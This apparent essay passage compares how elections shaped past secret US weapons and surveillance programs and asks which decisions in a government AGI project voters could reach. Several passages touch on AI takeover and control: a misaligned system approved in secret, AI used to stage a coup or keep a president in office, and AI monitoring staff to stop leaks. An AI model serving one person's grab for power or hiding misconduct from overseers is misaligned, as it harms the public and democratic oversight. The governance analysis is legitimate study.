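The government built the extra missiles anyway. Eisenhower's administration had planned for 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. In the autumn of 1961, after new estimates confirmed that there was no gap, McNamara recommended 1,000 by the end of the 1967 budget year, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Kennedy's budget office argued for fewer and lost. Kennedy asked why the country needed so many. The historian Tim Naftali told the JFK Library audience that the reason was political, because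 the Soviets might start a big program tomorrow and be ahead in four years.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to an election steering a weapons program. Kennedy campaigned on missiles, won, and bought more of them. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that Kennedy owed his victory largely to the issue and within months won increases worth more than 15% of the defence budget. The first claim is hard to prove, because almost any issue could have decided such a close election. Nixon might also have built more than 540 missiles, especially since the two targets have different dates. And if Friedman is right about candidates' images, Kennedy may have gained from looking strong even among people with no view on missile numbers. To the extent that the election did change policy, it did so because voters wrongly believed there was a missile gap.

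### Missile defence near cities

In November 1967, the US Army named the first ten areas it would survey for Sentinel, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Eight were near big cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) attributes the choice of areas near cities to officials who wanted to keep the option of a much larger system. The proposed Seattle site was inside the city limits, which puzzled Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics who had followed the arguments about missile defence for years. He wrote about it to the physicist Hans Bethe.

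Few senators objected at first. In June 1968 the Senate voted 72 to 12 against removing $227.3 million for Sentinel's construction, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 470*. But people near the proposed sites were becoming alarmed. Time's *The ABM* describes residents who resented losing desirable land, feared that the missiles might be unsafe, and thought the sites would make their towns targets in a war.

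The protests grew in late 1968, around the time Nixon won the presidency. According to nuclearabms.info, opponents objected at an Army meeting in Boston the following January, and Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts then wrote to the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird. The locations could surprise even people who followed the debates in Congress. One speaker at a hearing that month, recorded in *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, had gathered from the previous summer's House debate that the sites wouldn't be near population centers, but then learned that the Army had chosen a site near Chicago.

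Nixon's administration redesigned the system, renamed it Safeguard and put its first two sites at Air Force bases in Montana and North Dakota, where they would protect American missiles instead of cities. This dealt with the urban residents' complaints, but opposition in the Senate kept growing. The Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. Canada's ambassador reported that opponents planned a minority report, and that most commentators couldn't remember this happening before with a major defence system (Canada Declassified, *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*).

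The full Senate voted on Safeguard on August 6, 1969. An amendment that would have stopped both research and deployment failed by 89 to 11, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53*. Amendments that would have stopped only deployment nearly passed. One tied, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for Safeguard. Another failed by 51 to 49, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

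The opposition had grown from 12 votes to 49 in little more than a year, though the two votes aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerned construction money and only 84 senators took part. The 1968 election may explain a few of the extra votes, since it brought in some new senators. It also brought in a president who could redesign Sentinel without admitting a mistake of his own. But the protests were only beginning at the time of the election, so few people could have based their votes on the sites.

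Residents near the proposed sites had turned missile defence into a public issue, but scientists probably did more to change senators' minds. They gave senators reasons to oppose the system wherever it was built. Edmund Muskie of Maine told the Senate that he had found the scientists' scepticism about Safeguard persuasive, according to the Congressional Record. Unlike the engineers on Tern, many of these scientists were free to criticise the system in public.

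Still, Safeguard survived. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* reports that construction in Montana and North Dakota was well under way when Nixon signed a treaty on missile defences with the Soviet Union in May 1972.

### Shelters in the desert

The MX was a new nuclear missile, and the Air Force worried that the Soviets could destroy it in a surprise attack. Under President Carter, it planned to move 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviets wouldn't know which to hit. The plan involved some 10,000 miles of roadway across 47 desert valleys, according to EBSCO, and local politicians at first supported it because it would bring jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting* put the cost at $34 billion.

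Ronald Reagan did not immediately drop the MX shelters after defeating Carter in November 1980. Air Force planners continued preliminary work throughout 1981, according to Utah History to Go's *The MX Missile Project*. This is at odds with Van Frank's (2012) claim in *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* that MX lost presidential support with Reagan's election, which would make this a case of voters steering a program.

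In May 1981, the leaders of the Mormon Church came out against the plan. About 70% of Utah's population and all four of the state's members of Congress belonged to the church. Governor Scott Matheson predicted in Time's *Mormon leaders protest* that Reagan would find it hard to ignore the church. According to *40 years ago today* (2021), on the blog Today in Mormon History, Utah's senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, had been keen supporters of MX but immediately began leading the fight to keep it out of the state.

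Hatch had to face voters the following year, but Garn had just won a new six-year term, so fear of the next election can't be the whole explanation. Both men belonged to the church and may have respected its judgment.

Later that year, Reagan cancelled the shelters but kept the missile. Utah Digital Newspapers reported that the government would still deploy at least 100, placing the first ones in existing silos in other states. Members of Congress and military leaders had been arguing about the plan's cost and whether the country needed it, so Reagan had reasons besides the church's statement. Zwart (2012) also covers the work of the Townes committee, which studied how to base the missile. The timing and the senators' reversal suggest that local opposition mattered, but Reagan might have dropped such an expensive plan anyway.

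The church had also condemned the arms race in general. The New York Times dismissed this at the time as moral language in the service of a local interest. That seems a little unfair, but the church did get only what served the local interest. Reagan took the shelters out of Utah and Nevada and continued the arms race.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. It did not target a particular site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, because they wanted a mainstream movement.

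In 1982, ten states and 37 cities and counties put nuclear freeze measures on the ballot, reaching about 30% of American voters. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that the measure won easily in every New Jersey county. As with the later data-center ballot measures, people could vote on the issue separately from choosing a senator. But the freeze measures weren't binding, and New Jersey couldn't stop either superpower from making warheads the way a town can ban a data center on its own land.

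The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes, according to a Macmillan history textbook. It also passed a freeze resolution, but the Republican-controlled Senate blocked it, as Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) recounts. The Senate version had only 20 supporters when the House held an eight-hour debate on arms control, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*.

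Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze and won re-election in 1984. *The Other Eighties*, a history, describes the freeze movement losing strength after the 1982 midterms and faltering badly once Reagan had proposed a missile-defence program, nicknamed Star Wars, and won a second term. People could have supported both Reagan and the freeze, so his victory doesn't show that the public had turned against it.

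Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement changed Reagan's arms-control policy. Wittner dates the first signs that protest was having an effect to early 1981, when West European leaders were pressing the administration to reopen talks on nuclear missiles in Europe (*The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*). If he is right, the earliest pressure came through allied governments, well before most of the American ballot measures.

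In 1982 the White House set up a group of officials from several departments to counter the movement's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI*. This is good evidence that officials feared voters' reaction. But the group's job was to persuade the public, and a government that succeeds at this can keep its weapons.

Common Dreams credits the nuclear freeze movement with creating the conditions for Reagan to negotiate with the Soviets. But it also describes Soviet leaders halting nuclear tests and offering major reductions, which could explain much of the progress in arms control without any help from American voters. Former activists wrote many of the histories that give the movement credit, while historians of Reagan tend to play down its role. The movement probably made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, but there is less reason to think it made him build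 fewer weapons.

In December 1982, a month after the ballot measures, Congress did briefly delay one of them, the MX missile, by refusing to fund its immediate manufacture. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. The newly elected members didn't take their seats until January, so the November elections could have affected the vote only as a warning to sitting members. But many of those members had doubted MX before the freeze became a national issue, and they delayed the money without cancelling the missile.

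### A surveillance story held past an election

By the autumn of 2004, two New York Times reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was eavesdropping on Americans without permission from the special court that approves such surveillance. The paper's editors debated publishing the story before President Bush faced re-election in November and decided to hold it.

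Bill Keller, the executive editor, later said that some sources had pushed for publication before the vote because they wanted to hurt Bush, which made him wary of them. Washingtonian (2012) reports that the administration had also persuaded him and the Washington bureau chief that the story might endanger American lives. Lichtblau thought the administration had misled them.

The New York Times published the story in December 2005, thirteen months after Bush won re-election. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* reported that Risen was by then about to reveal the program in a book. A writer for WGBH (2014) reported that four New York Times journalists had told him the book affected both the timing and the decision to publish at all.

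The New York Times at first said only that it had held its NSA story for a year, which left open whether it had the story before the 2004 election. Its public editor, Byron Calame, kept asking, as Salon (2006) describes. In August 2006, executive editor Bill Keller acknowledged that the most important discussion took place "right on the eve of the election", according to Democracy Now!'s *New York Times Admits Holding NSA Story Until After ’04 Election* (2006).

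Publication might not have changed the result. Some voters would have been angry, but others might have concluded that Bush was doing everything he could to prevent another attack. Keller reasonably worried about letting sources use the paper to damage a candidate. But holding the story also affected the campaign, because it spared Bush an argument about whether he had broken the law. A few editors decided whether voters could take the program into account, after listening mostly to the officials whose conduct was in question.

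In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including those of people it didn't suspect of anything. In July, the House voted on an amendment by Justin Amash, a Republican, that would have limited collection to the agency's actual targets. It failed by 217 to 205, so it would have passed if seven members had switched sides. *Amash amendment to NDAA to defund bulk records collection* (2013) gives the party totals: Democrats supported it by 111 to 83, and Republicans opposed it by 134 to 94. Because both parties were so divided, a voter who objected to the program couldn't rely on the party label to choose a representative.

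A bigger majority didn't guarantee success either. In 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 for an amendment to restrict the NSA's warrantless searches of Americans' emails and other messages, but House leaders removed it in negotiations with the Senate. A former congressional aide who helped write the amendment describes this in a Cato Institute article.

The situation changed in 2015 because a federal appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of Section 215, the part of the Patriot Act used to justify the bulk collection of domestic phone records, and because the section was due to expire on June 1. The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 to 88 in May, and the Senate followed on June 2, a day after the deadline. The Intercept (2015) reported that supporters said the act would end the bulk collection, although some opponents feared it would authorize other domestic surveillance.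 Senator Patrick Leahy called it the most significant surveillance reform in decades, according to HuffPost.

The deadline probably mattered a great deal. Opponents needed a majority to stop the program in 2013, but in 2015 its supporters needed one to keep the legal powers behind it, so they had a reason to accept a compromise.

### Who changed the policy

| Case | What changed | What continued | Part played by elections |
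|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | A larger missile force than Eisenhower had planned | The missile program he had begun | Kennedy campaigned on it and won |
| Sentinel | First sites moved away from cities | Missile defence, as Safeguard | A new president took over as protests grew |
| MX shelters | Reagan cancelled the shelters | The missile | Reagan replaced Carter, but didn't cancel at once |
| Nuclear freeze | Possibly an earlier return to talks, and a delay to MX | The arms buildup | Nonbinding ballot measures, then Reagan's re-election |
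| NSA phone records | Congress ended bulk collection | Other surveillance | No election clearly decided it |

Legislators were involved in all the later cases, but they usually acted after someone outside Congress had raised the alarm: residents and scientists over Sentinel, a church over MX, and a leaker over the phone records. McCubbins and Schwartz would call this fire-alarm oversight.

The courts clearly affected only the phone records program, and even there they depended on the leak, because people can't easily challenge collection they don't know about. Companies mattered less than the courts. Phone companies had been handing over the records under secret court orders. Technology firms that wanted their customers' trust had an interest in reform, but the court ruling and the deadline would have forced Congress to reconsider Section 215 even without pressure from them.

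Voters still had some influence between elections. Hatch could guess what Utah's Mormons would think of a senator who defied their church, and Edward Kennedy could see that people in Boston were angry.

### Whether local impact explains success

Opponents of Sentinel and the MX shelters won definite changes within a few years, but historians still disagree about whether the much larger freeze movement changed anything. One explanation is that Sentinel and MX would have taken land in particular places. People living nearby could see what they stood to lose, had a reason to organize, and shared a senator or governor who needed their support. A nuclear war would have affected everyone, so no group of senators had a special reason to take up the freeze.

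Technical importance is a weaker explanation for which programs became public issues. In December 1960, a month after an election fought partly over missile numbers, the government approved its first single plan for nuclear war. McNamara told WGBH he was shocked to find in 1961 that its options were basically all-out attacks. A committee of senior officers had concluded that NATO couldn't start a nuclear war without destroying the Soviet Union, Western Europe and the United States, but only one copy of its report existed. How the country would use its missiles mattered at least as much as how many it had, but voters had no chance to debate the plan. McNamara had it revised by June 1962. The election helped in that it brought in someone who objected to the plan, but nobody could have chosen Kennedy for that reason.

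As with the data centers, though, local opposition tends to affect where a program goes more than what it does. People living near a project may instead support it. Utah's politicians first saw MX as a source of jobs, and a region that already depends on a program for work has good reason to defend it.

The Senate's votes on Safeguard fit the local explanation only partly, since opponents came closest to stopping missile defence after Nixon had moved the first sites away from the cities. The NSA case fits worse, because bulk collection of phone records had no site and threatened nobody's land, yet Congress ended it within two years of the leak, even though it was technical and secret. If reaching into every home with a phone counts as a local impact, so does the threat of nuclear war, and the comparison no longer explains why the freeze achieved less. The expiry date is a better explanation.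 Without it, the program's opponents would have had to win a vote like the one they had already lost on Amash's amendment.

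## Which decisions in a government AGI project an election could reach

By early December 2026, the US government had not announced a project to build AGI. A secret one could exist, as the Manhattan Project did, but the administration's public plans suggest otherwise. Clayton's task force will leave AI companies as the main managers of AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It has 120 days to report on those risks and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force on October 4, the report is due around February 1, 2027. That is too late for voters to have considered it in November 2026, and the next federal general election is in November 2028.

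OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has said that building AGI might go better as a government project, but that this doesn't seem likely on the current trajectory (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). A project could also come about gradually. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that control over AI is drifting towards the intelligence agencies through a series of hurried decisions. Officials often partly reverse these decisions, but some of the change usually remains.

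### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Their proposals differ a lot. In January, Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive a bill that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes the banned category as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Other proposals would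 have the government set safety standards and require companies to accept independent testing and report incidents. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press article carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could become law.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat supported Sanders's ban, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to survive a veto. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. Democrats could also attach a measure to a bill he wants. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign the annual defence bill with almost anything in it, because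 he wants more military spending.

The new majority can investigate without Trump's agreement. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

### The arguments over a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort.

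Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, so an elected government should command it, as it does the military. He argues that courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have long stopped the United States government from turning its weapons on its own citizens. He writes that AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he trusts startups less.

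Aschenbrenner's argument against leaving a superweapon with a CEO is reasonable. But the checks he relies on work partly because a president needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. He says in a footnote that a CEO with superintelligence could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose project had automated most of its staff.

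Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide it for months because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks this group will most likely approve a system that doesn't have the goals they intended. If the system does work as intended, a few people will have unprecedented power.

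He also expects companies to bring in the White House for self-interested reasons. A whistleblower may persuade a president who doesn't know about the project to stop it, but a president who is already involved may consider the whistleblower a traitor.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems. Both expect the government to get involved, and Aschenbrenner writes that officials shouldn't keep Congress uninformed again. But he is mostly concerned with who should give the orders, while Kokotajlo asks who will know enough to object to them. Even with an elected president in command, a project's leaders could make every important decision without voters knowing.

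The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left for nationalizing AI companies, because a weapon of mass destruction can't stay with "oligarchs" (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). When some readers took this as a call for a bailout, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation. Nationalization would let voters remove the people at the top, which they can't do with a company's owners. But Ackerman also worries about the "Security State", in which he says the industry is embedding itself. The agencies most likely to take over a military technology are part of it, so a lot would depend on which department took control.

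Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, always on the grounds that a powerful technology needs central management or even public ownership. It is fair to be suspicious of an argument that people make every time. But few people would now prefer a private market in nuclear weapons, which governments kept for themselves while private companies ran nuclear power stations.

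Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) also opposes government control, and proposes programming AI models to behave ethically so that nobody has to trust officials to follow their own policies. In a government project, though, an official would still have to decide what counts as ethical.

### Eight decisions

Suppose the government runs an AGI project through contracts with companies, and the public knows the project exists but the technical work is classified. The table gives a rough judgment of what voters could do about eight decisions in such a project.

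| Decision | Would voters see it? | Could they tell who was responsible? | Could a later election reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a project | Yes, if Congress votes on it | Yes, unless it grows out of many small steps | Early on, but less easily once rivals respond |
| Its budget | Perhaps the total | The president and Congress together | Yes, for future years |
| Its sites | Yes | Mostly | Yes, before construction |
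| Who commands it | The top official, at least | Yes, the president | Yes, but mainly in presidential elections |
| Who may use it | Only after a leak or an open dispute | Sometimes | Future uses only |
| Whether to delay a training run | No | No | Not after the run |
| What safety evidence is enough | Not without disclosure | Rarely | For later systems only |
| What instructions the system obeys | Only if the project publishes them | Rarely | Perhaps not |

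Voters would have much more influence over the first four decisions, which determine the project's size, location and leadership, than over the other four, which determine how dangerous it is.

### Starting, paying for and placing the project

If Congress created the project by law, voters would know about it and could look up how their representatives had voted. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to take part because the project would need trillions of dollars. But if Leicht is right about the drift towards the intelligence agencies, there may be no single vote to look up. An agency might first test companies' models, then restrict who can buy them, then station its own staff in the laboratories. Each step could seem sensible, and a voter who disliked the result would struggle, as French voters did in the 1950s, to work out which government had decided on it.

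A new president could cancel the project, but this would get harder with time. If China had started its own project in response, a candidate who promised to cancel it would have to explain why the United States should stop alone. The models the project had already trained would also remain unless the new president ordered them deleted.

Congress could cut the project's budget each year, but officials might respond by spending less on safety, as with Tern's software tests. Congress might also struggle to see the total cost. If companies paid for the data centers themselves because they also wanted to sell AI services, and the government bought access through dozens of contracts, no figure in the federal budget would show what the project cost.

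The choice of site is the easiest decision for voters to see, and the Ohio ballot measures show how strongly they can react. But the federal government generally doesn't have to follow local zoning rules on its own land, so a town's ban might not stop a federal data center.

### Who commands it and who may use it

Voters choose the president, who would choose the project's director. They can replace the president every four years, so leadership of the project is one of the clearer cases of electoral control. In midterm elections, they can only elect senators who might block the president's nominees.

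It could still be hard to know who was really in charge. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned during a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy. Lau and colleagues report that the board said it didn't intend to bring him back, then reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The public learned about this pressure on a private company because it was front-page news. A president would have many chances to put similar pressure on companies in a classified project, and voters would probably rarely hear about it.

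The public has already seen one dispute over who may use advanced AI. According to Reason, Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Defense Department unless the department promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which would have forced many large companies to stop working with it, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who publicly defended the department's position, is now a vice chair of Clayton's task force.

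People heard about these uses because a company could refuse them and go to court. In a government project, the same disagreement might take place between two officials with security clearances. Nationalizing the companies could therefore give voters more formal authority over how the military uses AI while removing one of the main ways they learn about it.

The AI would have users besides the military. In Kokotajlo's list of possible requests, a legal team wants help with lawsuits, a security team wants to identify employees who might leak, and a communications team wants to win arguments with critics. The public might accept the government using AI against foreign propaganda but not against the project's own critics. Voters could later elect someone who banned using it against critics, but those critics would already have lost the argument.

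### Training, safety and obedience

Aschenbrenner gives an example of the choices he expects. The project's safety measurements look ambiguous, and there are signs that the next system might go wrong. Officials must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months to become more confident, even though intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead.

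Voters would have almost no chance to influence a decision about whether to delay the project for three months over a safety problem. Federal general elections are two years apart, so a three-month period picked at random has a one-in-eight chance of including one. Even then, voters could influence the decision only if officials told them about it during the campaign, which would mean revealing both the safety problem and what officials knew about China. If officials skipped the delay and nothing went wrong, voters would learn little from the outcome.

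Deciding what safety evidence is enough would take longer, so an election could more easily happen before the decision is made. But voters would need experts to interpret the evidence, and Kokotajlo expects the White House to consult few outsiders because each of them could leak. He compares this with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued for a while and concluded it was safe. They were right, but nobody outside the project could check, and he expects arguments about AGI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

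The decision about whose instructions the system obeys may matter most to elections. Voters can reverse most bad decisions by electing someone else, but this one might affect their ability to do so. Kokotajlo asks whether an AI should always follow its most official source of instructions, or should warn the public if the people giving those instructions become corrupt. He also asks whose side it should take if the government and the company's leaders disagree. A system that obeyed the president personally could help him stay in office or hide what he had done.

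These instructions would also be easier to publish than most of the project's secrets. An enemy would gain little from reading that the system must refuse to help rig an election. Publication wouldn't prove that the system followed its instructions, but candidates could then debate them in terms voters could understand.

Even a bad public process can rule out a few terrible instructions, such as personal loyalty to one man, so one commenter on the post seems too pessimistic in doubting that publicity would achieve much. The commenter argues that power would go to whoever set the system's goals. If the developers told the president, he would end up with that power, and if they tried to let the public decide, the process would work as badly as American presidential elections already do.

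### How far AI might move between elections

METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter 80% success rate.

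If the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times in a two-year House term, a 64-fold increase. An AI that could complete 16-hour tasks at the start of the term could complete 1,024-hour tasks by the end, or about six months of full-time work.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, but about seven months since 2019.

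| Doubling time | Growth over a House term | Growth over a presidential term |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 300 times | About 87,000 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 7 months | 11 times | 116 times |

The figures for a presidential term mainly show how little a voter choosing a president can know about the systems that president will control. They aren't sensible forecasts, because few trends this steep last four years. The trend has also already passed 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Those tasks are mostly software work, and a system that can complete tasks 64 times longer isn't 64 times as dangerous or as useful. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a House member would end a term overseeing systems very different from the ones voters had discussed.

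Secrecy would put voters further behind. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the best secret system could complete tasks about 1.7 to 4.8 times longer than the best one voters knew about. New members of Congress also take office two months after the election, which is half the time AI needs for another doubling.

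### Whether the project could stay hidden

A project that costs trillions and fills enormous data centers would be harder to hide than Chevaline. Neighbours would notice the power lines, and companies would have to explain the spending to shareholders. The project's existence would probably be at most a shallow secret, so candidates could campaign for or against it.

But people can see a data center without knowing what it is for. The same chips can train a new system, run an old one or answer customers' questions. Albert Engel could see the Manhattan Project's houses in Tennessee but had no influence over the bomb, and someone looking at a data center in 2028 would be in much the same position.

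The people who know what is happening inside the project could leak it, but there may not be many of them. Aschenbrenner expects a core research team of a few hundred people at a secure location, and Kokotajlo notes that AI systems could do more of the research themselves. If each person who knows a secret has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% when 1,000 people know and 3% when 30 do. Leaks aren't really independent, since an alarming decision might drive several people to speak at once. But automation would remove potential leakers, and an AI that monitored employees might stop some of the rest.

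Leaders who fear exposure may still be more careful. They would have reason to expect a leak through foreign spies if not through employees, and a public accident could end their careers. But the same fear can lead them to hide more, as it can with covert action, and Kokotajlo expects that it will.

Officials also differ in how much they fear losing office. Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish him only through his party. A company executive who works on the project doesn't face voters.

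### Whether public interest in AI is enough

AI was already a major campaign issue in 2026, even if few voters ranked it first. WPXI reports that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, and the National Law Review reports that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation. A group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze, to halt all frontier AI development. A candidate in 2028 would find it hard to have no position on a government AGI project.

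The Nvidia scandal gives some idea of what Congress can do when people are paying attention. The New York Times reported on October 29 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at a big Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within a month, according to Lau and colleagues, the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip export limits to the defence bill. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released licensing records showing that his own party's administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May.

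Congress acted on this technical security policy while it could still make a difference, since none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. That is a better outcome than in most of the secret programs. But the committee chairman released the records on November 19, more than two weeks after the election, so voters couldn't consider them. Congress was also responding to a story about a suspected spy, and a disagreement about how to interpret a safety test would attract far less attention.

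The parties offer voters some choice on AI. Republicans have mostly supported faster development, while Democrats' positions range from audits to a permanent ban. Voters could probably use the 2028 election to make the government more or less cautious, but they would find it much harder to vote on a particular test or a three-month delay.

### Laws that expire

Congress could give voters more influence by authorizing the project for only a year at a time. Supporters would then have to pass a new bill to keep it going, as with the phone records program in 2015, and a majority in either chamber could block the bill. House Democrats won enough seats in November to do so alone, though they are about 31 votes short of the two-thirds needed to end a permanent project over a president's veto.

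Setting the expiry date a few months after each new Congress meets would let newly elected members vote on the project before it had moved far. But if the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold during even a one-year authorization. Congress could instead make the authority expire before the project trains a system above a set size, as Sanders's bill does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would need regular revision, because better methods can produce a more capable system with the same amount of computation.

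Congress may also renew the project without much thought. The defence bill, which West discusses, could help the president too, because if party leaders put the renewal in it, members would have to vote against soldiers' pay to stop the project. Requiring a separate vote would be fairer, although a later Congress could drop the requirement. Members might also fear that an expiry would leave existing systems unguarded. The law could address this by having an expiry stop only new training runs, while funding for security and monitoring continues.

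### Deciding in advance what happens when evidence is unclear

Voters could influence a rule that applies to every training run, though no election can decide whether to delay a particular one. For example, Congress could require the project to pause whenever its safety tests gave ambiguous results, unless the president signed a document explaining why it should continue and sent it to the relevant committees. The president already does something similar for covert action. He could still act within a day if China really was racing ahead, but his signature would let voters hold him or his party responsible when the document became public.

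The rule's effect would depend on who defined "ambiguous". If project staff chose the tests and interpreted the results, they might never report an ambiguous one. Outside auditors would help. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A president might also sign every document he was given.

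### Publishing results before elections

Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies publish their best internal systems' scores on capability tests and explain publicly why they think those systems are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the systems and let employees criticise the safety case publicly without approval. Congress could apply similar rules to a government project and require a full update in September of each election year.

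Few voters would read a safety case, but scientists and journalists would, and their reactions would give voters cues. Prat's model suggests that publishing test results is also less risky than publishing only officials' decisions.

Enemies would also read the published results. Kokotajlo thinks this would do less harm than officials will claim, because China's government will probably learn most of the information by spying, and a safety argument doesn't help anyone build a system faster. He is probably right about overall scores and instructions. But someone could use the details of an unfixed weakness to attack or trick the system, so the project would need to withhold some of them. An independent auditor would then have to confirm that the project wasn't hiding its worst results or presenting scores from last year's system as scores from the newest one.

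### Briefing the other side's candidates

Presidential candidates could receive classified briefings on the project in the summer before an election. A winner who had been briefed would at least know more about it on taking office than Truman knew about the Manhattan Project. The briefings would be especially useful in 2028, when Trump can't run. Vance is a member of Clayton's task force, according to Hindustan Times, so if he ran, he would probably know much more about the government's AI plans than his opponent.

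A candidate who knows classified information can't discuss it, as Nixon found in 1960. A challenger might even do more for voters without a briefing, because she could then repeat what she had read in newspapers. Both campaigns could get around this by agreeing beforehand on a few unclassified questions, such as whether they would let outside researchers test a system before the military used it. After the briefing, each candidate could answer publicly without revealing what she had learned. Voters would then know whether the briefing had changed her mind, but not why.

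### Confirming the people in charge

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Rejecting a nominee takes only a simple majority, and the president can't veto the result, so 56 Democratic senators could refuse someone they thought reckless. Confirmation hearings are usually public, even for jobs that involve secrets. Senators could ask a nominee what she would do if safety tests were ambiguous, and judge her answer along with her record. Presidents can avoid confirmation by leaving an acting official in charge, so the law would need to limit how long an acting official could serve.

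Senators would need help to ask good questions, and Congress hasn't decided who should provide it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no subpoena power, so the people running a classified project could decline to answer its questions.
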